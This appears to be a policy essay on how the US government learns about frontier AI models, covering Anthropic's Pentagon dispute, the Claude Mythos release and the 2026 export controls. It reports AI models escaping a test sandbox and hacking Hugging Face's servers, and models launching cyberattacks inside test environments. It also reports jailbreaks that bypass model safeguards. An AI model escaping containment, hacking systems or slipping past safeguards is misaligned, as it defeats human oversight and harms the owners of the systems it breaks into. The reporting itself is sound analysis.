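| The developer is hostile | A nuclear-armed rival | A supplier with interests of its own | No |
| State secrecy hides the work | Closed sites and official silence | Trade secrets and voluntary disclosure | In a different form |
| The US can catch up by funding research | Washington paid for much of the leading work | Private spending dwarfs public research budgets | Only for testing and defenses |
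| The remedy places no duties on citizens | Mostly higher taxes | Reports, tests and delays for American firms | No |
| The capability stays with its maker | Usually, for years | Customers get it at release, and rivals copy it | No |

### A developer that wants to talk

Tarun Chhabra runs national security policy at Anthropic. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast interview *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he described part of his job as telling officials what is coming in AI so they are ready. Soviet scientists also talked about their satellite, but the CIA could not tell whether to believe them. Officials can check much of what Chhabra tells them by testing the model.

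Even a friendly developer has commercial interests. Chhabra's job is both to warn the government and to sell it Anthropic's technology. Companies have reasons to make a model sound powerful to customers and safe to regulators.

Some American law is still designed for hostile developers. In 2010 Congress let the secretary of defense exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk," defined as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The law omits the usual protections for a contractor facing exclusion. Congress presumably left them out because most such adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used this law in 2026 against Anthropic, a company in San Francisco.

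### Secrets the government can ask about

A company hides its work mainly from competitors, and the government has ways to learn about that work that it never had with Soviet rockets. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, gives the president broad power to demand information about a company's AI work (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Hoover Institution, 2024). But officials have to know what to ask for, and they cannot request the test results of a model they have never heard of.

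The government has secrets that the companies need, too. Intelligence agencies may know what an enemy is trying to do with AI, while a company without that information can only guess which dangers to test for. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think security planners now need better information from AI companies, much as early Cold War ideas about deterrence depended on technical advice from nuclear scientists. But one of the national security experts they interviewed thought the main obstacle was a "visceral belief gap", not a lack of information. That is close to Betts's view of surprise attacks, in which leaders have the warning but doubt it.

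Sometimes the company does not know what its models can do either. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it thought was a closed environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This surprised OpenAI even though it had built the models and designed the test. Officials who had read all the company's files the week before would probably have been surprised too. The government therefore needs to run its own tests, including ones the company has not thought of.

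### What public money can still buy

DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 is $4.322 billion. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its fiscal year 2025, roughly 18 times as much. By Pruet and colleagues' rough estimate, the United States has more than five million graphics processors dedicated to AI. DARPA's whole budget would come to about $860 per processor, while one advanced processor costs tens of thousands of dollars.

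This comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because DARPA funds research while much of the companies' money goes into computers that serve customers. But training a frontier model also takes a great many computers. ARPA's old method of funding several small teams to try different approaches might find a better way to train models, but funding on that scale could not cover the cost of training a frontier model. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital, staff and experience in the foreseeable future.

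Chhabra puts the leading American models six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Sasha Baker, his counterpart at OpenAI, puts the lead at around six months. Americans built these models first, as Heilmeier advised, but this time the government had not ordered the work and did not automatically know about it. Learning about a frontier model costs much less than building one. Public money can still pay for expert testers, secure computers and defenses that no company would find profitable.

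The government can also buy access to a domestic company's models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. An official who buys a finished model learns a good deal about it, but later than an ARPA program manager, who saw a project when it was still a proposal.

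The government also has less influence as a buyer than ARPA had. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*, so the agreement accounted for at most about a third of one percent of it.

### Duties, rights and informal pressure

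After Sputnik, most Americans contributed to the response by paying taxes. The main exception was nuclear physics, where the Atomic Energy Act restricted what private citizens could own and publish. But the prospect of a better Soviet rocket didn't force anyone to change what they sold. With frontier AI, nearly every remedy imposes requirements on an American company, which may have to report a model, submit it for testing, delay its release or turn customers away.

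The company can refuse, lobby or sue. It owns the model, its executives have a right to criticize the government, and it can demand a hearing before officials punish it. Many of its researchers are foreign citizens, who may not be able to get security clearances or may not want to work for one country's military.

Congress can bind American companies by law, which it could never do to a Soviet design bureau. Zelikow and colleagues think the Defense Production Act already lets the president compel companies to join a defense program and claim the chips and electricity the program needs. They advise against relying on nationalization or coercion, because the government needs companies that are still able and willing to innovate.

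Officials have mostly relied on requests. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht observes that companies have been obeying the administration without being legally required to. Anthropic wanted to give more organizations access to Mythos but held off when officials objected. OpenAI temporarily withheld its GPT-5.6 models. Leicht thinks the companies cooperate partly because their own models alarm them and partly because they fear what the government might do if they refused.

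In June 2026, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the government's concerns. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

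Leicht calls the controls an overreaction by officials who felt left out, and concludes that no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first. If so, the government has gained a kind of advance notice that Congress never required. But the arrangement is fragile, because it depends on how much companies fear a particular administration and neither side's obligations are written down.

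### A capability that spreads

A Soviet missile was dangerous because of what the Soviet government might do with it. Moscow shared some weapons, including the SA-6 missiles that shot down Israeli aircraft in 1973, but it chose who got them and delivery took time. When a company publicly releases a model, allies, criminals and rival governments can all get it the same day.

A company can limit access, as Anthropic did by first offering Mythos to about 40 organizations. Even then, competitors who can only use a model through the internet can learn from it through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Chhabra thinks the American lead would be closer to 18 months without distillation by Chinese companies. Baker is more cautious and expects China's researchers would have very capable models anyway. Both work for companies that want Washington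 to stop distillation, so they have a stake in these estimates.

Baker is more worried that distillation copies a model's skills without its safeguards. Open-weight models have a similar problem, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. For this reason, Zelikow and colleagues favor a presumption against releasing the weights of a frontier model until an independent party has tested it.

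The spread of models does help officials anticipate what a rival will be able to do, as ARPA's missile defense research did. If Chinese developers are six to nine months behind, tests of an American model give a fair preview of what China will soon have. The preview is less useful if a Chinese company takes a different approach, as DeepSeek did to get around its shortage of chips.

### Who should look for the surprise

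The British government came closest to restating the post-Sputnik doctrine for AI. When it founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it made the institute's mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The wording does not specify an adversary, so the surprise could come from any laboratory, including a domestic one.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The change brought the institute closer to the defense agencies that might act on its findings. But a list of dangers may omit the next one, so an organization that wants to minimize surprise has to be careful with such lists.

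Zelikow and colleagues want the United States and its allies to go much further. Philip Zelikow directed the 9/11 Commission, and his co-authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They propose a public enterprise built on the British and American institutes. Its two main jobs would be to work out what the worst people could do with the most advanced AI and to develop countermeasures. Companies would do much of the technical work. The enterprise would not regulate them, because Zelikow and colleagues see regulation as a job for each national government.

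The boldest part of the plan is to train models for their capacity to do harm. Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, which sometimes requires scientists to handle or develop dangerous pathogens. Companies have no commercial reason to build such models, but a government that built them would learn what an enemy could achieve and what signs to look for if one tried. Heilmeier used the same argument to justify developing a technology before an enemy does.

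A harmful model could be stolen or escape. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the British institute's test environments, though nobody had trained them to do harm. Zelikow and colleagues want the government to regulate the safety of this work as strictly as it does research on the worst pathogens. After the events of 2026, such regulation looks like a condition for starting the work.

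The United States has adopted part of the plan. CAISI, the successor to the American institute, tests models from the leading companies, and Chhabra says the government now tests the safeguards on the most capable public models. Executive Order 14409 added voluntary early access. It also gave the National Security Agency a central role, whereas Zelikow and colleagues had been content to let civilian institutes lead.

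The international part has fared worse. Zelikow and colleagues wanted a coalition from the start because talent and chip supply are spread across many countries, but the June export controls moved away from that. The government also does not appear to have created a countermeasures effort on the scale they envisioned.

Others have called for a state-led project to build the most advanced AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The government would know everything about a model it had ordered, and could keep the model secret. But the commission still proposed to pay existing AI and data center companies instead of replacing them. Zelikow and colleagues thought it was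 too early to decide whether governments should lead such a project, and wanted governments to learn to assess the dangers first.

Leicht expects the government to take more control whatever anyone recommends, and he worries about who will hold it. Once an intelligence agency classifies the important information, outsiders can no longer tell whether its judgments are sound. He would keep civilian agencies involved, protect whistleblowers, pass a modest law soon and build up independent testing organizations. Two such organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

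Independent testers make it harder for a company or an agency to hide a mistake, but they usually see only what the company agrees to show them, so a law or trust is still needed. Zelikow and colleagues' proposal fits the problem of surprise better than a state-led project does, because the government lacks knowledge of the models rather than the models themselves. But the proposal requires companies to speak openly with a government that may also be their customer, their regulator and their opponent in court.

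### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has dealt with the government in all of these roles. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

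On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security. The two threats seem hard to justify for the same company.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Michael is the Pentagon's research chief, a post descended from the one York held after Sputnik. He was arguably the official most responsible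 for avoiding technological surprise, and he made the case against a company that is a leading source of it.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

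In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, under a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly. That law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic would shape how each behaved. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision, and the two rulings don't conflict because the California case applied a different, narrower law.

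The Pentagon has a serious concern about relying on a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses, because a commander could discover a model's limits during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, objects that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the Pentagon could have dealt with it by choosing another supplier, as Lin wrote it was free to do, and Amodei had offered to help with the change.

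The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

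### Whether companies will still speak freely

While Anthropic was fighting the designation, it still warned the government about Mythos, briefing senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model. It later offered government partners access. Amodei discussed the model at the White House on April 17. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around the same time.

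Anthropic also had a strong incentive to disclose, because it wanted the government to drop the designation and could use Mythos to show officials what they would be giving up. It feared the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue as contractors left. A company with nothing to bargain for might have disclosed less. The episode is therefore good evidence that disclosure can continue during a lawsuit, but weak evidence that it will continue when it does not help the company.

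The contents of Michael's memo are more worrying. His reasons for distrusting Anthropic included its public statements and a question that one of its executives had asked about a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the question to Palantir, a defense contractor, and the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the raid. Lawyers at other AI companies have probably noticed that Michael used a single question as evidence of a security risk.

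In briefs supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions from one side of the case, and they do not identify anyone who has withheld information. The appeals court offered some reassurance by agreeing that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. In its view, the Pentagon had punished the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

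A developer may find it hard to rely on that distinction. An engineer who finds a model unsafe for some military use can tell the Pentagon, but the company risks exclusion if it then refuses to allow that use. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat. Anthropic made a similar argument in its rehearing request, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

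Pressure probably makes companies more likely to announce a new model to officials and less likely to share their doubts about it. An announcement gives the government a date and test scores, but doubts are often more useful for warning because they concern what the tests may have missed. The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, which takes away its main reason to test each new version itself. It will then depend more on what other agencies find and what Anthropic chooses to tell it.

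## Claude Mythos: what officials knew and did in 2026

Anthropic told US officials about Claude Mythos before it gave a limited group of organizations access to the model on April 7, 2026. The government was slow to act on that warning. Nine weeks later, it forced two newer versions off the market in less than a day. Many of the details come from unnamed officials and company staff who spoke to reporters while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon.

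### Warnings before the release

By early 2026, people who followed AI closely had good reason to expect a model like Mythos. At the end of 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that advanced models had begun to find large numbers of previously unknown software flaws, as Goldstein recalls in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI—and Global Security* (Council on Foreign Relations). Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, found about 500 such flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

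The public learned about Mythos through a leak on March 26. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could search online. The draft called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and described a plan to offer it early to organizations that could use it to strengthen their software. Anthropic blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that a few customers were already testing a new model.

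Some senior officials may have known about Mythos before the leak. On March 29, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote on April 10 that the warnings went back at least a month, which would predate the leak. But Fortune was relying on Axios' reporting, so the date is uncertain.

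Around the end of March, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's parent company and two security firms. They asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report summarized in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed AI deregulation but became worried after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*.

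Anthropic also briefed government agencies about the model. An unnamed company official gave the fullest account in a Bloomberg story, which the Miami Herald ran as *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. The official said that before the limited release, Anthropic had told senior people across the government what Mythos could do in attack and defense. They included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, from banks to power plants. On April 7, another company official declined to tell Axios whether Anthropic had also briefed the Pentagon.

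If the company's account is right, the officials it briefed had tactical warning, because they knew who had trained the model and roughly how good it was. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, also publicly estimated that other companies would release something similar in six to 18 months.

### The limited release and the bank meeting

Anthropic announced the limited release in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the program that offered the model. The company wrote that Mythos Preview, the first version, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a few had survived decades of human review. According to Goldstein, developers had not yet fixed about 99% of the flaws.

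An attacker with the same model could have found and used those flaws before anyone repaired them. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to 11 large companies and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It hoped they could repair the flaws before models of similar ability became common. Fortune reported that some security experts and open-source developers objected, arguing that the world would be safer if every defender had the model.

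That same Tuesday, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest US banks at the Treasury. The executives came from Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Officials also urged the banks to use Mythos to search their own systems. Within ten days, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing the model.

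Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, so the evidence for it does not come only from anonymous sources. The meeting was the government's quickest known response to the limited release, and it took almost no effort to arrange, partly because many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting.

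Anthropic appears to have made the decision to hold back the public release itself, though officials may have encouraged it. Hassett also said that the company had agreed to wait "until our officials have figured everything out." But Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to offer this version to everyone, and the draft that leaked in March already described a cautious release to a small group.

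### Which agencies could use the model

Not every agency that had heard about Mythos could use it. The National Security Agency was using the model by April 19, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 17 that the agency had received the model about a week earlier.

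| Agency | Reported access to Mythos Preview | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testing it by April 21 | Press reports |
| NSA | Using it by April 19 | Two unnamed sources |
| Treasury | Still negotiating on April 21 | Press reports |
| CISA | None on April 21, full access around June 10 | Two unnamed sources for each report |

British intelligence officials had said by mid-April that they could use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute. If the reports are right, the British government had access to the model almost two months before the American agency that helps protect civilian networks did.

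Anthropic says it briefed CISA before the release, so ignorance does not explain the agency's delay. CISA had also lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, and the president wanted to cut its budget by up to another $707 million. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associated CISA with a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the cuts caused the delay, but a smaller staff would have had trouble making full use of the model even in April.

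Even with access, CISA still lacked clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's sources. In June, officials were discussing whether CISA should coordinate Mythos scans of other federal agencies' networks, according to three people, one of them a White House official, cited in Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). By then, the private partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

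### The test on classified systems

At a Senate hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, said Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems" during a government test. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Social media users soon turned the remark into a report that an AI had hacked the NSA.

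An unnamed US official corrected the claim on June 23. The correction appeared in an Associated Press story, which KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the test together. Mythos found some vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but that did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

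Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, also warned against taking the remark literally. In a post quoted in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, he wrote that the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. Warner made the claim while arguing for mandatory testing of new models, which gave him a reason to choose the most dramatic version. Even the corrected version is worrying, since the systems were among the government's most secure.

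### Disagreements inside the White House

Bessent led much of the response because he feared attacks on the financial system. He thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis et al., 2026) bases this account on unnamed officials and others familiar with the dispute. People on one side of such a dispute have a reason to call the other side slow, but the delays were public. On May 21 the White House again postponed an executive order on AI.

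Officials also disagreed about Anthropic. On April 17 Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei to discuss the model. Axios reported that one US official complained the company was using its "Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government," while another said every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's products. Officials who suspected a sales pitch had a reason to discount Anthropic's warnings, even if the warnings were accurate.

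Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, eight weeks after the limited release. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organizations. The company said this followed several weeks of close work with the government, but the expansion soon became another source of distrust. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to.

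### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work. The government had tested Fable before the release and approved it, according to a person close to the company cited in a Reuters story that Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

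Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. The government found out on June 11, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem on an unrelated call with White House officials, who sent him to Bessent. Two people familiar with Amazon gave this account to Herrera and Nolan.

The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

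Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. It couldn't even let its own foreign employees use the models. Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on a single company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, later said such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global reported.

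The government gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks said publicly that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly." A person familiar with the calls told Lawrence that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. Someone close to the company denied this and said officials had given Anthropic no details.

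Amazon's discovery may have triggered the order without being its only cause. The Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable. If so, the agency may have been hurt by the controls it sought. Defense One (2026) reported that, according to an unnamed official, the NSA's red teams, which attack the government's systems to find weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos after the order. Britain's AI Security Institute also lost access.

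### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic complied but disputed the need for the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, it wrote that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company also said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

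Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, disclosed something the June 12 statement had not mentioned. In one instance, Fable had identified a flaw and also produced code showing how to exploit it. But Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If that is right, keeping Fable from foreign users did little to keep this particular ability from them. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, but the company named the models it used, so outsiders with the Amazon report could check the result. More than 100 security specialists asked the government to lift the order and wrote that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

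The comparison does not fully answer the government's worry. Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard in only a couple of days, and officials could reasonably wonder what a determined intelligence service would find in a month. Anthropic answered that it had set Fable to refuse many harmless requests as a margin of safety, so a minor bypass could unlock some of those without unlocking dangerous abilities. As of the June 30 post, the company knew of no method that unlocked a wide range of harmful uses.

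Anthropic's earlier warnings had also made its argument harder to believe. For more than two months it had told officials that Mythos was powerful enough to threaten national security. It then asked them to accept, within 90 minutes, that a weakness in the safeguards of a closely related model was unimportant. Both claims could be true, but only someone who understood the technical difference between them would have been reassured.

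### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

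He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless programming requests. The company said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That verdict on the old safeguards makes the original order look harder to justify, though the report of it comes from Anthropic.

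Under Lutnick's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to a Reuters report cited by DW, the German broadcaster. The government had no such commitment about future models in March. Lutnick could restore the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

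### Who was surprised

Mythos probably surprised the most senior officials before April 7. Vance's reported alarm after his briefing suggests the model exceeded his expectations, but he learned about it early enough to call the companies together. Most of the public learned about it from the leak, and the banks that did not already have the model had little time to prepare before the Treasury meeting.

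Before March, officials could have expected models that were better at hacking, but no public evidence shows that they knew Anthropic was training Mythos. After the company told them, the larger failure was in how they acted on the information. CISA reportedly waited until June for access, and Bessent and Cairncross spent part of the spring arguing over who should do what.

When Anthropic released Fable, it said some bypasses were likely, so the discovery of one should not have been a surprise. But officials and the company had never agreed on how serious a bypass had to be before the government should step in. In June, Bessent and Lutnick had to judge a technical report in about a day without such a standard. They acted before settling whether other models could do the same thing, a question Anthropic says it had answered by that night.

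They could argue that a mistaken order was easy to reverse, while a successful attack by a foreign intelligence service might not be. That is a fair reason for a short pause. But the order lasted 18 days and took the models away from people who were using them for defense. That was a lot of disruption for a precaution against a capability that attackers could apparently get elsewhere.

Eisenhower had years of strategic warning before Sputnik but never a reliable launch date. Officials in 2026 heard about Mythos from the company that built it. In both cases the government was less prepared for the consequences than for the technology itself. Unlike Eisenhower, who had no power to stop a Soviet launch, Lutnick could get an American model withdrawn in one evening.

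The Commerce Department showed that it could stop an American company from offering a model, at least while the company chose to obey. This qualifies Goldstein's judgment in April that only the AI industry, not the government, could contain the risks of Mythos. The department's legal authority is less clear, since export specialists told Reuters that the rules do not normally cover remote use of a model. Anthropic complied within hours in June and negotiated, so the government never had to defend its reading of the law before a judge.

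## How the US government learns about unreleased models

Anthropic told officials about Mythos voluntarily. Under President Biden, the largest developers had to report to the government on the models they were building, but President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. Since then, federal officials have relied on voluntary testing agreements and, from June 2026, on Executive Order 14409, which also depends on companies' consent.

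| Channel | Trigger | Who receives what | When | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under the 2023 order (ended 2025) | Amount of computing | Commerce Department: plans, security measures, test results | Every quarter, under a proposed rule | Officials see only what the company measured |
| CAISI agreements | A company offers a model | CAISI: the model, often without its safeguards | Before and after public release | Companies with no agreement |
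| Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber test and the company's consent | NSA and other agencies: access to the model | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Internal and open-weight models |

### Compulsory reports, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed quarterly reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

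The reporting requirements would have depended on computing power. A company would have had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any computing cluster above a set network speed that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. It would also have had to report its plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a law firm's summary.

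The six-month outlook mattered because training can be quick. A cluster that just met the threshold would need

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days, to train a model that just met the other one. Real clusters run below their top speed, but even at 40% of it the job would take about a month. A company could therefore start and finish such a model between two quarterly reports, and officials who received only past results would hear about it afterward.

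The proposed reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*. Officials could also have sent follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. A covered company with nothing to report would have had to confirm that every quarter, so officials could have distinguished it from a company that had failed to report.

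This system would have given officials strategic warning that a very large model was coming, and roughly when, before anyone could test it. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, which makes the trigger clear and hard to dispute. But that number is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do. Better methods let developers get more from the same computers, as DeepSeek did, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

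The trigger depended on training, not release, so it would also have covered a model that the company meant to keep for its own staff. No federal channel has that advantage today.

The department had not finalized the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He called the requirement to submit safety tests too burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported. Quarterly reporting never began, so there is no evidence of whether officials would have understood the reports or acted on them.

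### Testing by agreement

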